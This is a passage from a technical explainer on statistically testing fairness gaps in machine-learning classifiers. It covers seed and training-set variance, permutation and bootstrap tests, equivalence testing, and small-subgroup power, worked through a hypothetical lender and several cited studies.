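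Averaging over bootstrap samples has a similar limit. The samples all come from one training set, so any peculiarity of that set stays in the average. The spread between the models trained on these samples still helps to estimate how far a new dataset would move the gap. Each bootstrap sample also contains only about 63% of the distinct people in the training set. When the lender trains on 225 members of group B, a bootstrap sample would include about 142 of them, some more than once, which might make the gap larger.

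Cooper and colleagues also combined their models into a single classifier that takes a majority vote and makes no prediction when self-consistency is below 0.75. The combined classifier's gap can differ from the average gap of the models inside it. With random forests on COMPAS, it made no prediction for about 54% of each racial group. Among the people it did classify, the error rate fell to between 23% and 24% in both groups, but the gap in true positive rates, calculated as in the table, grew from 12 to 27 points.

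The largest datasets in the study gave much steadier results. On 576,978 mortgage records from Texas, logistic regression had an error rate of 17.5% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and 14.1% for others, with standard deviations of at most 0.2 percentage points. The true positive rates were about 83% and 90%, respectively. Cooper and colleagues consider the gap small enough to describe the mortgage results as close to fair, but chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap this steady in a dataset this large.

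### Changing only the seed

With neural networks, fairness gaps can also move between training runs on identical data. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier evidence of this in language models. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds, and found that measured fairness varied significantly between them. Amir and colleagues found that methods for reducing bias in models of clinical text brought no statistically significant improvement once they accounted for variation between seeds.

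Ganesh and colleagues tested which source of randomness was responsible. They used census records of 195,665 Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000, and kept the same training and test sets throughout. They trained a small network 50 times in each of three settings. One setting varied both the starting weights and the order of the training data, one varied only the weights, and one varied only the order.

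The study's fairness measure was average odds, the mean of the absolute gaps between groups in true and false positive rates. It varied much more between runs than the F1 score, the measure of overall performance. Nearly all of the variation in average odds came from the data order. Fixing the order sharply reduced the spread, but fixing the starting weights left it about as large as before.

The network's fairness also kept changing within a run, long after its overall performance had settled. Ganesh and colleagues recorded average odds after every epoch (one pass through the training data) from the 100th to the 300th. In runs with the same data order, average odds rose and fell together despite different starting weights, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 when runs shared starting weights but used different data orders. The same pattern appeared in a second census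 task and in a task with photographs of celebrities.

They trace this to uncertain predictions for the smallest group, women with high incomes. The percentage of people whose prediction changed at least once between epochs was almost twice as high in this group as in any other. The true positive rate for women is calculated only from this group, so changes in its predictions can noticeably move average odds while hardly affecting the F1 score.

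The most recent training examples have the largest effect on the fairness gap. After one more epoch on the same data in the same order, 1,000 saved networks with different training histories had nearly the same average odds. A final epoch that ended with equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women reduced the disparity about as well as some established methods. An unfavourable order increased it while largely preserving overall performance. A developer could therefore change the result of a fairness audit by changing only the order of the training data.

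Ganesh and colleagues suggest estimating seed variance from the spread over the epochs of one training run, which takes less computation than training many networks. In their data, the distribution across epochs was similar to the distribution across networks, and a test for a difference gave p = 0.712. They incorrectly describe this p-value as the probability that both sets of scores came from the same distribution. With about 200 values in each set, the test could reliably have detected only fairly large differences. Still, the cumulative distributions never differed by more than 0.07, so the shortcut seems reasonable for this network. It measures only the effect of the seed, because the people in the data stay the same.

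These experiments used a small network, and a larger model might behave differently. A new seed doesn't always change the direction of a gap. In the skin-lesion study described earlier, accuracy was higher for female patients with all five seeds. Cooper and colleagues also mention later work by Ko and colleagues, who found that combining deep networks into ensembles improved fairness. This is consistent with some of the disparity in single networks being random.

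### What retraining adds to the standard error

Whether this movement belongs in the standard error depends on the estimand. A claim about one fixed model can ignore it, but a claim about the procedure cannot. If an evaluator trains one model and tests it on separate people, the variances from the test set, the training set and the seed add:

SE² = V_test + V_train + V_seed.

V_test is the ordinary sampling variance of the gap. V_train is the variance of the population gap across training sets, and V_seed is its variance across seeds.

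In the lender's data, the gap of 0.08 has a sampling variance of about 0.0024, or a standard error of 0.049. Suppose the population gap varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 across training sets and 0.03 across seeds. The table shows how this variation affects a claim about the procedure if the measured gap stays at 0.08.

| Evidence | V_test | V_train | V_seed | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
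| One model, 500 good borrowers in the test set | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.076 | 1.0 |
| One model, 50,000 good borrowers | 0.00002 | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.059 | 1.4 |
| 25 seeds on one training set, 50,000 good borrowers | 0.00002 | 0.0025 | 0.00004 | 0.051 | 1.6 |
| Ten new training sets with one seed each, 50,000 good borrowers | 0.00002 | 0.00025 | 0.00009 | 0.019 | 4.2 |

A hundred times as much test data would raise z from 1.6 to about 16 for the fixed model, but only from 1.0 to 1.4 for the procedure. The procedure's standard error cannot fall below √(0.0025 + 0.0009), or about 0.058, because more test data only makes the estimate for the same model more precise. Averaging over seeds removes most of V_seed but none of V_train, which falls only when the evaluator collects new training sets.

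In the second row, the gap is highly significant for the fitted model but not for the procedure. A procedure can also have a gap that some of its models lack. If the procedure's true average gap is 0.08, and the gaps of individual models follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.058, about one model in twelve will have no gap or a gap in the opposite direction. An auditor would be right to find no bias against group B in such a model, but a researcher could not conclude from it that the procedure is fair.

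If the evaluator changes the random seed for every fold in a single run of k-fold cross-validation, a t-test on the folds also accounts for the variation due to the seed, because it widens the spread between folds. A two-proportion test on the pooled predictions ignores this variation, but with ten folds that omits only about 0.00009 from a variance of 0.0024.

The training set is a bigger problem, because neither test can detect an effect that all the folds share. If each person's influence as a training example is unrelated to their own test result, the standard error for the procedure in the lender's case would be about 0.07 instead of 0.049.

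An evaluator with only one dataset can estimate the missing part by retraining on bootstrap samples and testing the models on the same held-out people. With a small test group, the spread between those models will be too wide, because it includes individual predictions that flip independently and would average out in a larger group. The self-consistency formula roughly estimates how much to subtract.

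## Alternative tests: counting people and modelling dependence

For a fixed model, the standard error of a gap depends on the number of people tested in each group and on the groups' rates. The simplest alternative to a t-test on fold-level values is therefore to ignore the folds and count people. A test of a claim about a training procedure must also account for dependence between the models, which only some of the alternatives do.

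### Testing one frozen model on new people

Freezing a model means finishing its training, tuning and choice of decision threshold before looking at any test results. The test then has four steps.

1. Set some people aside before training, or collect new ones afterwards.
2. Train the model on everyone else and freeze it.
3. Apply it to the people set aside, and count the ones the metric concerns: everybody for a selection rate, actual positives for a true positive rate, and approved people for a positive predictive value.
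4. Run a two-proportion z-test on the two groups' counts.

The estimand is the gap of that one model. The test assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the population the evaluator cares about, and that none of them influenced the model. An evaluator who tries several thresholds on the test set and keeps the one with the smallest gap violates the second assumption.

In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) give a formula for the gap in false negative rates. It also works for this test, because the gap in true positive rates is the same number with the opposite sign. The formula uses a separate variance for each group, and for the lender it gives z = 0.08 / 0.049 ≈ 1.63 and p ≈ 0.10, compared with 1.74 and 0.08 for the pooled version. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses such a test to define unfairness,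 so a classifier violates statistical parity if the test rejects a gap of zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how large a disparity must be to reach significance in a group of a given size.

Setting aside a test set leaves fewer people for both training and testing. Suppose the lender has only the 1,250 applicants and sets aside 30% of them. The test set then holds about 120 of group A's good borrowers and 30 of group B's. The standard error rises to 0.09, so the gap would have to reach about 0.18 to be significant. The model also learns from 875 people instead of 1,250.

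### Pooling the out-of-fold predictions

Cross-validation avoids that loss. The evaluator runs it once, preferably with stratified folds, and puts all the out-of-fold predictions in one table, where each person appears once. The two-proportion test on that table uses all 500 good borrowers and has a standard error of 0.049.

The central limit theorem of Bayle and colleagues supports this test for the average gap of the k fitted models (ten here), if the algorithm is stable enough and each group is large enough. The result applies to the final model, trained on everybody, only to the extent that it resembles these ten. One can check this without knowing any outcomes by applying the ten models to the same new applicants and seeing how often the decisions differ and whether the gap in selection rates changes from model to model. If the ten models hardly ever disagree, the final model, which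 is trained on slightly more data, will probably agree with them too.

For a claim about the training procedure, the test leaves out the effect of drawing a different training set, which all ten models share.

When cross-validation is repeated 30 times, each applicant has 30 predictions, and counting all 37,500 separately would overstate the evidence, just as the naive t-test does. The evaluator should first average each person's predictions, so that a good borrower approved in 18 of 30 repetitions contributes 0.6. The standard error of each group's rate is then the standard deviation of these averages divided by the square root of the number of people in the group.

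### Permutation tests

A permutation test, such as the one Alu and colleagues used, shuffles the group labels instead of using a normal approximation. It is appealing because the procedure is the same for any metric. DiCiccio and his co-authors, most of them at LinkedIn, wanted one system that engineers could use with whatever metric they had.

Shuffling all the group labels gives an exact test only of the null hypothesis that the two groups have the same joint distribution of features, outcomes and predictions. Statisticians call this the strong null. A fairness criterion is a weak null because it requires only that one metric be equal. Groups can have equal true positive rates but differ in the share of their members who are actually positive, in which case the shuffled datasets do not resemble the real one.

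DiCiccio and colleagues simulated such a case. Each group had 200 people, of whom 80% were positive in group A and 20% in group B, and the classifier had a true positive rate of 90% in both. The real comparison is between about 160 positives and about 40, so the gap has a standard deviation of

√[0.9 × 0.1 × (1/160 + 1/40)] ≈ 0.053.

Shuffling gives each group about 100 positives, and the standard deviation falls to

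√[0.9 × 0.1 × (1/100 + 1/100)] ≈ 0.042.

Gaps that are ordinary in the real data therefore look unusual next to the shuffled ones. With a ratio of 1.25 between the two standard deviations, a two-sided test at the 5% level should have a false positive rate of about 12%. In 10,000 simulations, the rate was 12.16%.

The error can go the other way. If 10% of group A's 1,000 people and 40% of group B's 250 people were positive, each group would have 100 positives, but shuffling would divide them 160 to 40. By the same calculation, the test's false positive rate would be about 1.4%, and the test would miss real gaps. A plain shuffle does no harm with the lender's data because both groups have a base rate of 40%. In the hospital data that Alu and colleagues simulated, readmission rates depended on gender, so a plain shuffle could misstate the p-value.

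The repair is to studentize the gap, which means dividing it by its standard error.

1. Compute the gap in the real data and divide it by its standard error.
2. Shuffle the group labels, leaving each person's outcome and prediction together.
3. Compute the gap and its standard error again in the shuffled data, and divide.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times or more.
5. The p-value is the share of shuffled statistics at least as far from zero as the real one.

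In large samples, the studentized gap and its shuffled counterpart both follow a standard normal distribution under the weak null, whatever the base rates, so comparing them is valid again. The proof requires each group to have some positives and a true positive rate not too close to 0 or 1. In the same simulation, the studentized test had a false positive rate of 4.86%. The test also limits the chance of declaring the wrong group disadvantaged to half the significance level.

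The last line of the method's published pseudocode needs correcting before use. It counts the shuffled statistics that fall below the real one and doesn't divide by the number of shuffles, so strong evidence of a gap would give a large number instead of a small one.

For metrics without a simple standard error, the algorithm estimates one by bootstrap, which is slow to repeat inside every shuffle. The paper's software instead runs the bootstrap once, for the real gap, and divides all the shuffled gaps by their overall standard deviation. The paper reports about the same results with this shortcut. It makes the test close to an ordinary z-test with a bootstrapped standard error, because the shuffling contributes only the shape of the distribution.

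They also examined FairTest, an open-source package that tests the correlation between a protected attribute and a model's errors without studentizing. They simulated an attribute, similar to age, that was uncorrelated with the errors but affected their size. At the 5% level, FairTest reported a correlation in 75% of simulations and the studentized test in 4.3%. In a second setting, they measured how often each test detected any dependence between the errors and the attribute. FairTest detected it 1% of the time and the studentized test 5%. Rejecting at random 5% of the time would have done as well as the studentized test and better than FairTest.

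A simpler fix for true positive rates is to shuffle the group labels only among people who are actually positive. DiCiccio and colleagues justify this by assuming that the positives in both groups have the same distribution of features. That assumption is stronger than necessary for a frozen model that only approves or rejects. If the two true positive rates are equal, the model's decisions about good borrowers are interchangeable between groups, whatever the borrowers' features. The test is then Fisher's exact test, which uses a formula for the probabilities instead of shuffling. For the lender it gives p ≈ 0.10. It also works for small groups, though it tends to be cautious. It doesn't extend to AUC, which depends on the whole distribution of scores.

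All these tests treat the model as given, so the estimand is again the gap of one fixed model, or of the k fitted models if the predictions are out-of-fold.

The same is true of a more elaborate test by Si, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections*. It measures the minimum total distance that people's features would have to move for the classifier to satisfy the criterion exactly on the test data. The minimum is reached by moving a few people near the decision boundary across it, and a large minimum counts as evidence of unfairness. The method can test equalized odds or several groups at once, and its null hypothesis can allow a gap up to a chosen size. Si and colleagues acknowledge that for one criterion and two groups, Welch's t-test on individual people or a permutation test would do. Over 1,000 random splits of three datasets, their test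 and Welch's gave similar results for equal opportunity. With an ordinary support vector machine, for example, their test rejected the null hypothesis in 68% of splits of a heart-rhythm dataset and Welch's in 76%, and both rejected it in every split of COMPAS. These shares do not show which test is better, because nobody knows which of the retrained models had a gap.

Testing equalized odds on a frozen model doesn't require optimal transport. Actual positives and actual negatives are different people, so the z statistics for the two rates are independent, and the sum of their squares follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom if both gaps are zero. For the lender, the sum is 1.74² + 0.72² ≈ 3.5, which gives p ≈ 0.17.

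### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap gives an interval for the gap rather than a yes-or-no result. The evaluator keeps the model and its predictions fixed, draws about a thousand bootstrap samples of the test set, computes the gap in each, and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. For the lender's true positive rates, the interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.18, the same as the one from the formula. The bootstrap is more useful for metrics whose intervals have no convenient formula, such as the ratio of false negatives to false positives.

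The bootstrap can fail in small groups. DiCiccio and colleagues tried one common version, the basic bootstrap, on their simulated case, and its false positive rate was 10.8%. This is probably because group B had only about 40 positives, and the classifier missed about four of them. In a sample where the classifier misses only one, the resampled rates vary very little, and the interval is far too narrow. DiCiccio and colleagues recommend the studentized permutation test instead.

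Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty used the bootstrap in *Robustness of Fairness* to compare how much fairness and accuracy vary. They trained twelve versions of logistic regression on each of two datasets, kept each model fixed, and resampled the held-out people 800 times. On COMPAS, with 1,150 people held out, the standard deviation was 1.5 percentage points for the plain model's accuracy and 4.5 points for its absolute gap in true positive rates between Black and white defendants. On a corrected version of the German Credit data, with 400 people held out, the corresponding standard deviations were 2.1 and 5.9 points.

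Most of this difference comes from how many people each metric uses. Accuracy uses all 1,150 defendants, while the gap uses only those who reoffended, split into two groups. If 350 Black and 170 white defendants had reoffended and both true positive rates were near 50%, counting people would give the gap a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points.

Kamp and colleagues also adjusted the models to satisfy equal opportunity. On COMPAS, the average absolute gap fell from 22 points to 3.5, and its standard deviation fell from 4.5 to 2.5. Taking absolute values accounts for nearly all of the drop in standard deviation, so the drop is little evidence that the adjustment made fairness more stable. If the signed gap varied around zero with an unchanged standard deviation of 4.5, its absolute value would average 3.6 and have a standard deviation of 2.7.

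Absolute gaps cause a second problem for the bootstrap. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* that the ordinary bootstrap fails where a statistic has a corner, as the absolute value does at zero. Bootstrapping the signed gap avoids this problem.

An interval from a resampled test set includes only V_test, the variance from who was tested. Adding V_train and V_seed, at the values assumed earlier, would widen the lender's interval for the procedure's average gap to between −0.07 and 0.23.

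### Discounting the counts for dependence

The discount that Barrainkua and colleagues apply to pooled counts, described earlier, is the first step of a Bayesian method that produces a probability distribution for each metric instead of a p-value.

1. Divide each group's pooled counts by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. The result is the "effective" confusion matrix.
2. Add one to each of the four counts. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each combination of four probabilities is, given the counts. Adding one corresponds to starting with no preference among the combinations.
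3. Draw four probabilities from that distribution, use them to generate a new confusion matrix, and compute the metrics from it.
4. Repeat step 3 many times.

With ten folds and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The lender's group B has 72 true positives, 28 false negatives, 18 false positives and 132 true negatives. Dividing each count by 1.9 gives 37.9, 14.7, 9.5 and 69.5, so the 250 people count as about 132.

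Discounting the lender's counts lowers the probability that group A really has the higher true positive rate from about 96% to about 90%. Generating a new confusion matrix in step 3 lowers it again, to roughly 80%, because this adds the sampling error of another dataset of the same effective size. The new matrix is appropriate for predicting what a repeat of the study would find, but an evaluator who wants to know about the underlying rates should compute the gap directly from the probabilities drawn in step 3.

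The difficulty is finding ρ. Barrainkua and colleagues start from a reference algorithm, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and assume that its ρ is 1/k or lies somewhere between 0 and 1/k. They then estimate how much more or less variable another algorithm is. They get each algorithm's variance by comparing cross-validated results from two halves of the dataset, as SHARP does. On German Credit, five such splits were enough for a steady estimate. If r is the other algorithm's variance divided by the reference's, then

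ρ = [(r − 1) + r(k − 1)ρ₀] / (k − 1),

where ρ₀ is the reference's correlation. (The paper defines r the other way up, but its derivation works only with this definition.) Put more simply, the other algorithm's divisor is r times the reference's. An algorithm twice as variable as the reference has ρ ≈ 0.31 with ten folds, and its counts shrink by 3.8.

The approach relies on several assumptions that are hard to check. The reference value is a guess, and so is the assumption that all algorithms have the same variance within a single fold. The variances from half-sized datasets are too large, and the method works only if they are too large by the same factor for every algorithm. The discount also applies when the model hardly changes between folds, even though the pooled counts are correct in that case.

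To test the method, Barrainkua and colleagues divided German Credit into ten folds in 10,000 different ways and used the spread of the results as the ground truth. When they assumed ρ = 1/k, regions meant to hold 95% of the results held all of them for the support vector machine, but only 90% for logistic regression combined with the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which flips some decisions at random. Estimating ρ for the second algorithm doubled the area of its region, which then held 99% of the results.

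Their main experiments compare two algorithms on accuracy and on the gap in true positive rates between younger and older borrowers. They count one algorithm as better only if it leads by more than 0.01 on at least one measure and doesn't trail by more than that on the other. In one comparison, the first algorithm was more accurate and the second fairer in 80% of the 10,000 divisions. The first seemed better overall in only 4% of divisions, and the researchers picked one of these. An evaluator who ran cross-validation once and got this division would have drawn the wrong conclusion. With ρ = 1/k, the method gave the usual outcome a probability of 0.44 and the misleading one 0.32. With ρ estimated for each algorithm and the reference value between 0 and 1/k, the probabilities were 0.64 and 0.22.

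In a second comparison, one algorithm was better overall in 83% of divisions. On another unusual division, fixing ρ at 1/k gave that algorithm a 0.32 probability of being better and its rival 0.36. Using estimated values of ρ gave the algorithm at least 0.51 and its rival at most 0.17.

The method's result still depends on how the data are divided. An earlier study compared two support vector machines on a single division, and its figures suggested that one was both more accurate and fairer. That was true in 46% of the 10,000 divisions, but the method gave 78% when applied to the division in that study.

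The benchmark is also flawed because all 10,000 divisions contain the same 1,000 borrowers. Their spread measures only the noise from dividing the data, which is usually the smaller part of the uncertainty. A region that contains nearly every result from these borrowers could still miss the procedure's average in the population. The experiments are good evidence that the method makes a single run of cross-validation a less misleading guide to other runs, but weak evidence of the method's accuracy as a test of a training procedure. They also do not test a gap between two groups under one algorithm.

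### The median p-value from repeated splits

Researchers can also combine p-values from repeated splits instead of fold-level values. Auerbach and colleagues run a complete, valid test on each split, take the median of the p-values, and reject the null hypothesis if the median is below half the significance level (0.025 for a test at the 5% level).

The rule is valid however strongly the splits depend on each other. Let α be the significance level. Under the null hypothesis, each p-value falls below α/2 with probability at most α/2. The expected share of p-values below α/2 is therefore also at most α/2, and this bound holds whatever the correlations between p-values. For the median to be below α/2, that share must be at least one half. The share cannot be negative, so by Markov's inequality it reaches one half with probability at most (α/2) / (1/2) = α.

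The naive t-test is valid only if the splits are independent, and its standard error shrinks with each added split. The median of the per-split p-values instead settles at the typical p-value of a single split as the number of splits grows.

That also makes the rule conservative. Suppose the lender repeatedly tests on a random 20% of the applicants and the model barely changes between splits. Each test set has 20 of group B's good borrowers, and the median p-value would be about 0.4, whether there are a hundred splits or ten thousand. The naive t-test on the same hundred splits gave t = 8.1. With half the applicants in each test set, the median would be about 0.25, and the observed gap would have to reach about 0.16 for the rule to reject the null hypothesis.

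Splits are repeated because the result of a single split depends on luck, a problem that statisticians have called the "p-value lottery". Relying on a single split also makes manipulation easy. An analyst who secretly tried ten independent splits and reported the best one would find a significant result 40% of the time when there was no real effect. Auerbach and colleagues prove that the median rule is harder to manipulate in this way with enough splits. Seven are enough when the p-values are independent. Real splits overlap, so their p-values are not independent, and the paper gives no minimum number for that case.

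They take for granted that an existing algorithm has a gap, and test whether another algorithm could reduce it without being less accurate for either group. The null hypothesis is that no permitted algorithm improves on the current one. This matters in American discrimination law, where an organisation can defend a practice that harms one group more than another as necessary for its business. The defence fails if a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. In each round, the analyst trains a candidate algorithm on one part of the data and uses the rest to test whether it is more accurate for the first group, more accurate for the second, and fairer. The p-value for the round is the largest of the three tests' p-values.

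They applied this to an algorithm that a hospital used to enrol about 3% of its patients in a programme for people with complex needs. The data covered 43,202 white and 5,582 Black patients. They measured accuracy for each group as the average number of chronic illnesses among its enrolled patients, and unfairness as the difference between the two averages. Under the hospital's algorithm, enrolled Black patients had on average 1.2 to 1.6 more chronic illnesses than enrolled white patients in each of seven random splits, so Black patients had to be sicker to be enrolled. A random forest trained to predict illness reduced the difference to between 0.1 and 0.4, and selected sicker patients from both groups. The seven p-values were all below 0.001, with a median of 0.0001. Further tests showed the difference could be reduced by up to 64% without losing accuracy.

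Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that a better algorithm exists. Failing to reject it is harder to interpret, because there may be too little data or the analyst's method for finding candidate algorithms may be poor.

Applying the median rule to an ordinary fairness gap changes what it tests. In the hospital study, one null hypothesis covers all the splits, because if no permitted algorithm is better, then no candidate from any split is better. With a fairness gap, each split tests a different model, and its p-value is valid only if that model has no gap. The combined null hypothesis is therefore that all the fitted models are fair. With enough test cases, the rule would reject even for the procedure described earlier, whose models each disadvantage one group or the other but whose average gap is zero.

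### Matching the question to the test

| Evaluator's question | Suitable test | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Does this particular model have a gap, and are there people it has not seen? | Two-proportion z-test on those people, or Fisher's exact test if the counts are small | Nobody in the test set may have influenced training or tuning |
| The same, for AUC or another metric without a simple standard error | Studentized permutation test | A plain shuffle of group labels can give the wrong p-value if base rates differ |
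| How large could this model's gap be? | Interval from the formula, or a bootstrap of the signed gap | Too narrow in very small groups |
| Does this model violate equalized odds? | Chi-squared test on the two z statistics, or the optimal-transport test | A rejection does not show which rate differs |
| There is only one dataset. Do the models trained on it have a gap? | Two-proportion test on pooled out-of-fold predictions, one per person | Says little about the final model if the fitted models disagree |
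| Does the training procedure tend to produce a gap? | Ideally, new training sets. With one dataset, SHARP on signed gaps or discounted counts | SHARP trains on half the data, and discounted counts rely on a guess about ρ. The corrected resampled t-test mostly covers a fixed model, and the 5×2 test has little power |
| Which of two algorithms is likely to come out fairer and more accurate? | Posterior distributions from the effective confusion matrices | Tested only on repeated divisions of the same people |
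| Could another algorithm be fairer without losing accuracy? | Median p-value over repeated splits, at half the significance level | Failure to reject may mean that the search for candidates was poor |

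## Small groups and many comparisons

A test with the right false positive rate can still miss a real gap, and it often will when groups are small. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power, which means the test would detect a real gap of a given size 80% of the time.

### The smallest gap a test can find

A two-proportion test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true gap is about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero for 80% of estimates to reach significance.

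Suppose one group has 100 actual positives, the other has 1,000, and both true positive rates are near 0.8. The standard error of the gap is

√[0.8 × 0.2 × (1/100 + 1/1,000)] ≈ 0.042,

so the test finds only gaps of about 12 points or more at least 80% of the time. It would detect a real gap of five points about 22% of the time. Even then it would mislead, because an estimate has to exceed 0.082 to be significant. The significant estimates would average about 0.11, twice the true gap.

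| Positives in the smaller group (1,000 in the larger) | Standard error | Gap found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.090 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.042 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 0.022 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.05 |

The size of the smaller group limits how small a gap the test can detect. If that group has 100 positives, unlimited data on the larger group would only lower the detectable gap from 12 points to 11. More folds do not help either, because the average over the folds still comes from the same 100 people.

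### "Not significant" is not "fair"

In Wang's example, a system selects 12 of 40 people in one group and 80 of 200 in another. The gap is ten points against the smaller group, with a 95% interval from 26 points against it to 6 points in its favour. A significance test would not reject equality, but the data are as consistent with a severe disparity as with none. Wang advises collecting more evidence, avoiding confident claims in either direction, and considering whether the potential harm justifies acting anyway.

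An ordinary significance test passes a model unless the data prove a gap, which rewards a developer for having little data. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) uses the standard version, called TOST (two one-sided tests):

1. Choose a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap, before seeing the results.
2. Test the null hypothesis that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance.
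3. Test the null hypothesis that it is at least as large in the other direction.
4. Pass the model only if both tests reject.

With each test at the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% interval for the gap lies within the tolerance. The lender's interval runs from about 0.00 to 0.16, so its model would fail with a tolerance of ten points. Even a perfectly fair model, with a true positive rate of 0.8 in both groups, would pass only about 45% of the time with the lender's 400 and 100 good borrowers. To confirm with 80% power that a fair model is within five points, an evaluator needs about 1,100 positives in each group.

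Large datasets create the opposite problem for ordinary tests, which will flag even a trivial gap as significant. An equivalence test avoids this because more data make it easier to confirm that a gap is small.

Failing an equivalence test does not prove that a model is unfair. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) includes a test for unfairness, which certifies a violation only if the gap exceeds the tolerance in a direction chosen beforehand. For the lender, with a tolerance of five points, the usual normal approximation gives z = (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.049 ≈ 0.6 and a one-sided p of about 0.27, so the test does not certify a violation. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) has a two-sided version, whose test statistic is zero whenever the estimated gap is within the tolerance.

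An evaluator can answer most of these questions with a single 95% interval, although it is slightly stricter than TOST. With a tolerance of ten points, the evaluator could read the interval as follows.

| 95% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.03 to 0.05 | Within tolerance, possibly zero |
| 0.02 to 0.08 | A real gap, but within tolerance |
| 0.04 to 0.16 | A real gap, possibly beyond tolerance |
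| 0.12 to 0.24 | A violation |
| −0.02 to 0.18 (the lender) | Unresolved |

Statistics cannot supply the tolerance. Regulators sometimes have, and the pricing paper takes its limits from existing guidance.

### A test that adapts to group size

Groups get small quickly when an evaluator combines attributes to check intersectional subgroups, such as Black women over 50. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, by Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, compares each subgroup's selection rate with everyone else's and chooses a statistical test based on sample size. It counts the people selected and rejected, both inside and outside the subgroup, and uses a large-sample z-test if all four counts are at least 30.

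If any count is below 30, the method adds one to every count and draws many possible gaps from a Dirichlet distribution, much as Barrainkua and colleagues do with their discounted counts. It reports a violation if the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero.

The z-test fails in tiny groups because its variance formula, p(1 − p)/n, gives zero when the model selects nobody or everybody. One test set from the Adult Income data contained two girls under 18 in the racial category "Other", and the model predicted a high income for neither. The z-test's interval for their gap ran from −0.204 to −0.192, which is far too narrow for a group of two. A bootstrap gave the same interval because resampling two identical predictions produces no variation. The Bayesian interval ran from −0.190 to 0.488. For the 1,522 Black people in a test set, the z-test and the Bayesian method agreed almost perfectly.

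The Bayesian interval reflects the uncertainty better, but it depends heavily on the added counts. With one added to each count, the expected selection rate for the two girls is 25%, compared with about 20% for everyone else. The method therefore suggests that the model slightly favours girls, although it selected neither of them. When Ferrara and colleagues based the added counts on the training data, one version of the interval ran from −0.236 to 0.037.

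Some groups are too small for any gap to be significant. If a model rejects 90% of people overall, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before the test can find it disadvantaged. At that rate, the probability that all 35 are rejected is 0.9³⁵, or about 0.025, the most that a two-sided test at the 5% level allows in one direction. If the model rejects only 30% of people overall, six rejections in a group of ten are enough.

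Ferrara and colleagues compared their method with a fixed rule that flags any gap above ten points. They used Adult Income, COMPAS, German Credit and a dataset of 649 Portuguese school students, with 20 random splits of each. In one small COMPAS subgroup, the fixed rule flagged a gap in about half of the splits, while their test never did. In one large Adult Income subgroup, their test detected a gap that was too small for the fixed rule to flag. These examples show that the two rules behave differently, but not which is right, because nobody knows the true gaps and a test with little power would also give the same result on every split.

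The exact cut-off matters little. Across all subgroups and splits of Adult Income, the method found 1,097 violations with a cut-off of 30 and 1,098 with a cut-off of 10. Using the z-test whenever every count was at least one raised the total to 1,159.

### Using significance during training

Developers often try to reduce gaps by adding a fairness penalty to the training loss. An ordinary penalty applies to every measured gap, so training may make the model less accurate in order to reduce gaps that arose by chance in the training data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces a penalty called SAFER that mostly ignores gaps that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

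SAFER builds on the significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. The lender's excess is zero. With twice as many people and the same rates, the interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.15, and the excess would be about 0.01. The researchers compute these intervals with the size-adaptive method.

During training, SAFER penalises the part of each subgroup's gap that exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. It treats this threshold as fixed within each training step to keep the model from lowering the penalty by increasing the standard error instead of reducing the gap. It derives the standard error from a likelihood-ratio statistic, which is more stable than the usual formula when counts are small. It also applies a weak additional penalty to all subgroups, because otherwise training stalls once the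 gaps approach the threshold.

The researchers tested SAFER on five datasets. For each method, they considered only the penalty settings that at least halved the average significant excess in true positive rates, then chose the one with the lowest log-loss (a measure of prediction error). On Adult Income, SAFER's log-loss was 0.383, compared with 0.411 for an ordinary penalty on squared gaps. Its advantage was at most 0.009 on the other four datasets. The comparison favours SAFER somewhat, because SAFER was designed to reduce this excess.

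German Credit gives clearer evidence for ignoring gaps that aren't statistically significant. An ordinary model averaged only 0.3 significant gaps among 31 subgroups there. SAFER kept log-loss at about 0.53 even with a strong penalty. Without the significance threshold, the same penalty raised log-loss to 0.69, about what a model would get by predicting 50% for everyone.

A further experiment used simulated data in which the true positive rate was 0.85 for the main group and 0.70 for some subgroups. In subgroups with about six positives each, an ordinary penalty reduced the average gap by 0.090 in the training data but only 0.037 in the test data, so much of its apparent success was overfitting. At a similar log-loss, SAFER reduced the gap by 0.098 in the training data and 0.071 in the test data.

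The same 15-point gap was significant in about 9% of cases when a subgroup had five positives, 52% with 30 and 95% with 120. SAFER therefore misses most real gaps in the smallest groups. The researchers recommend calling such groups "unresolved" and looking for other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the organisation makes its decisions.

### Two studies of education data

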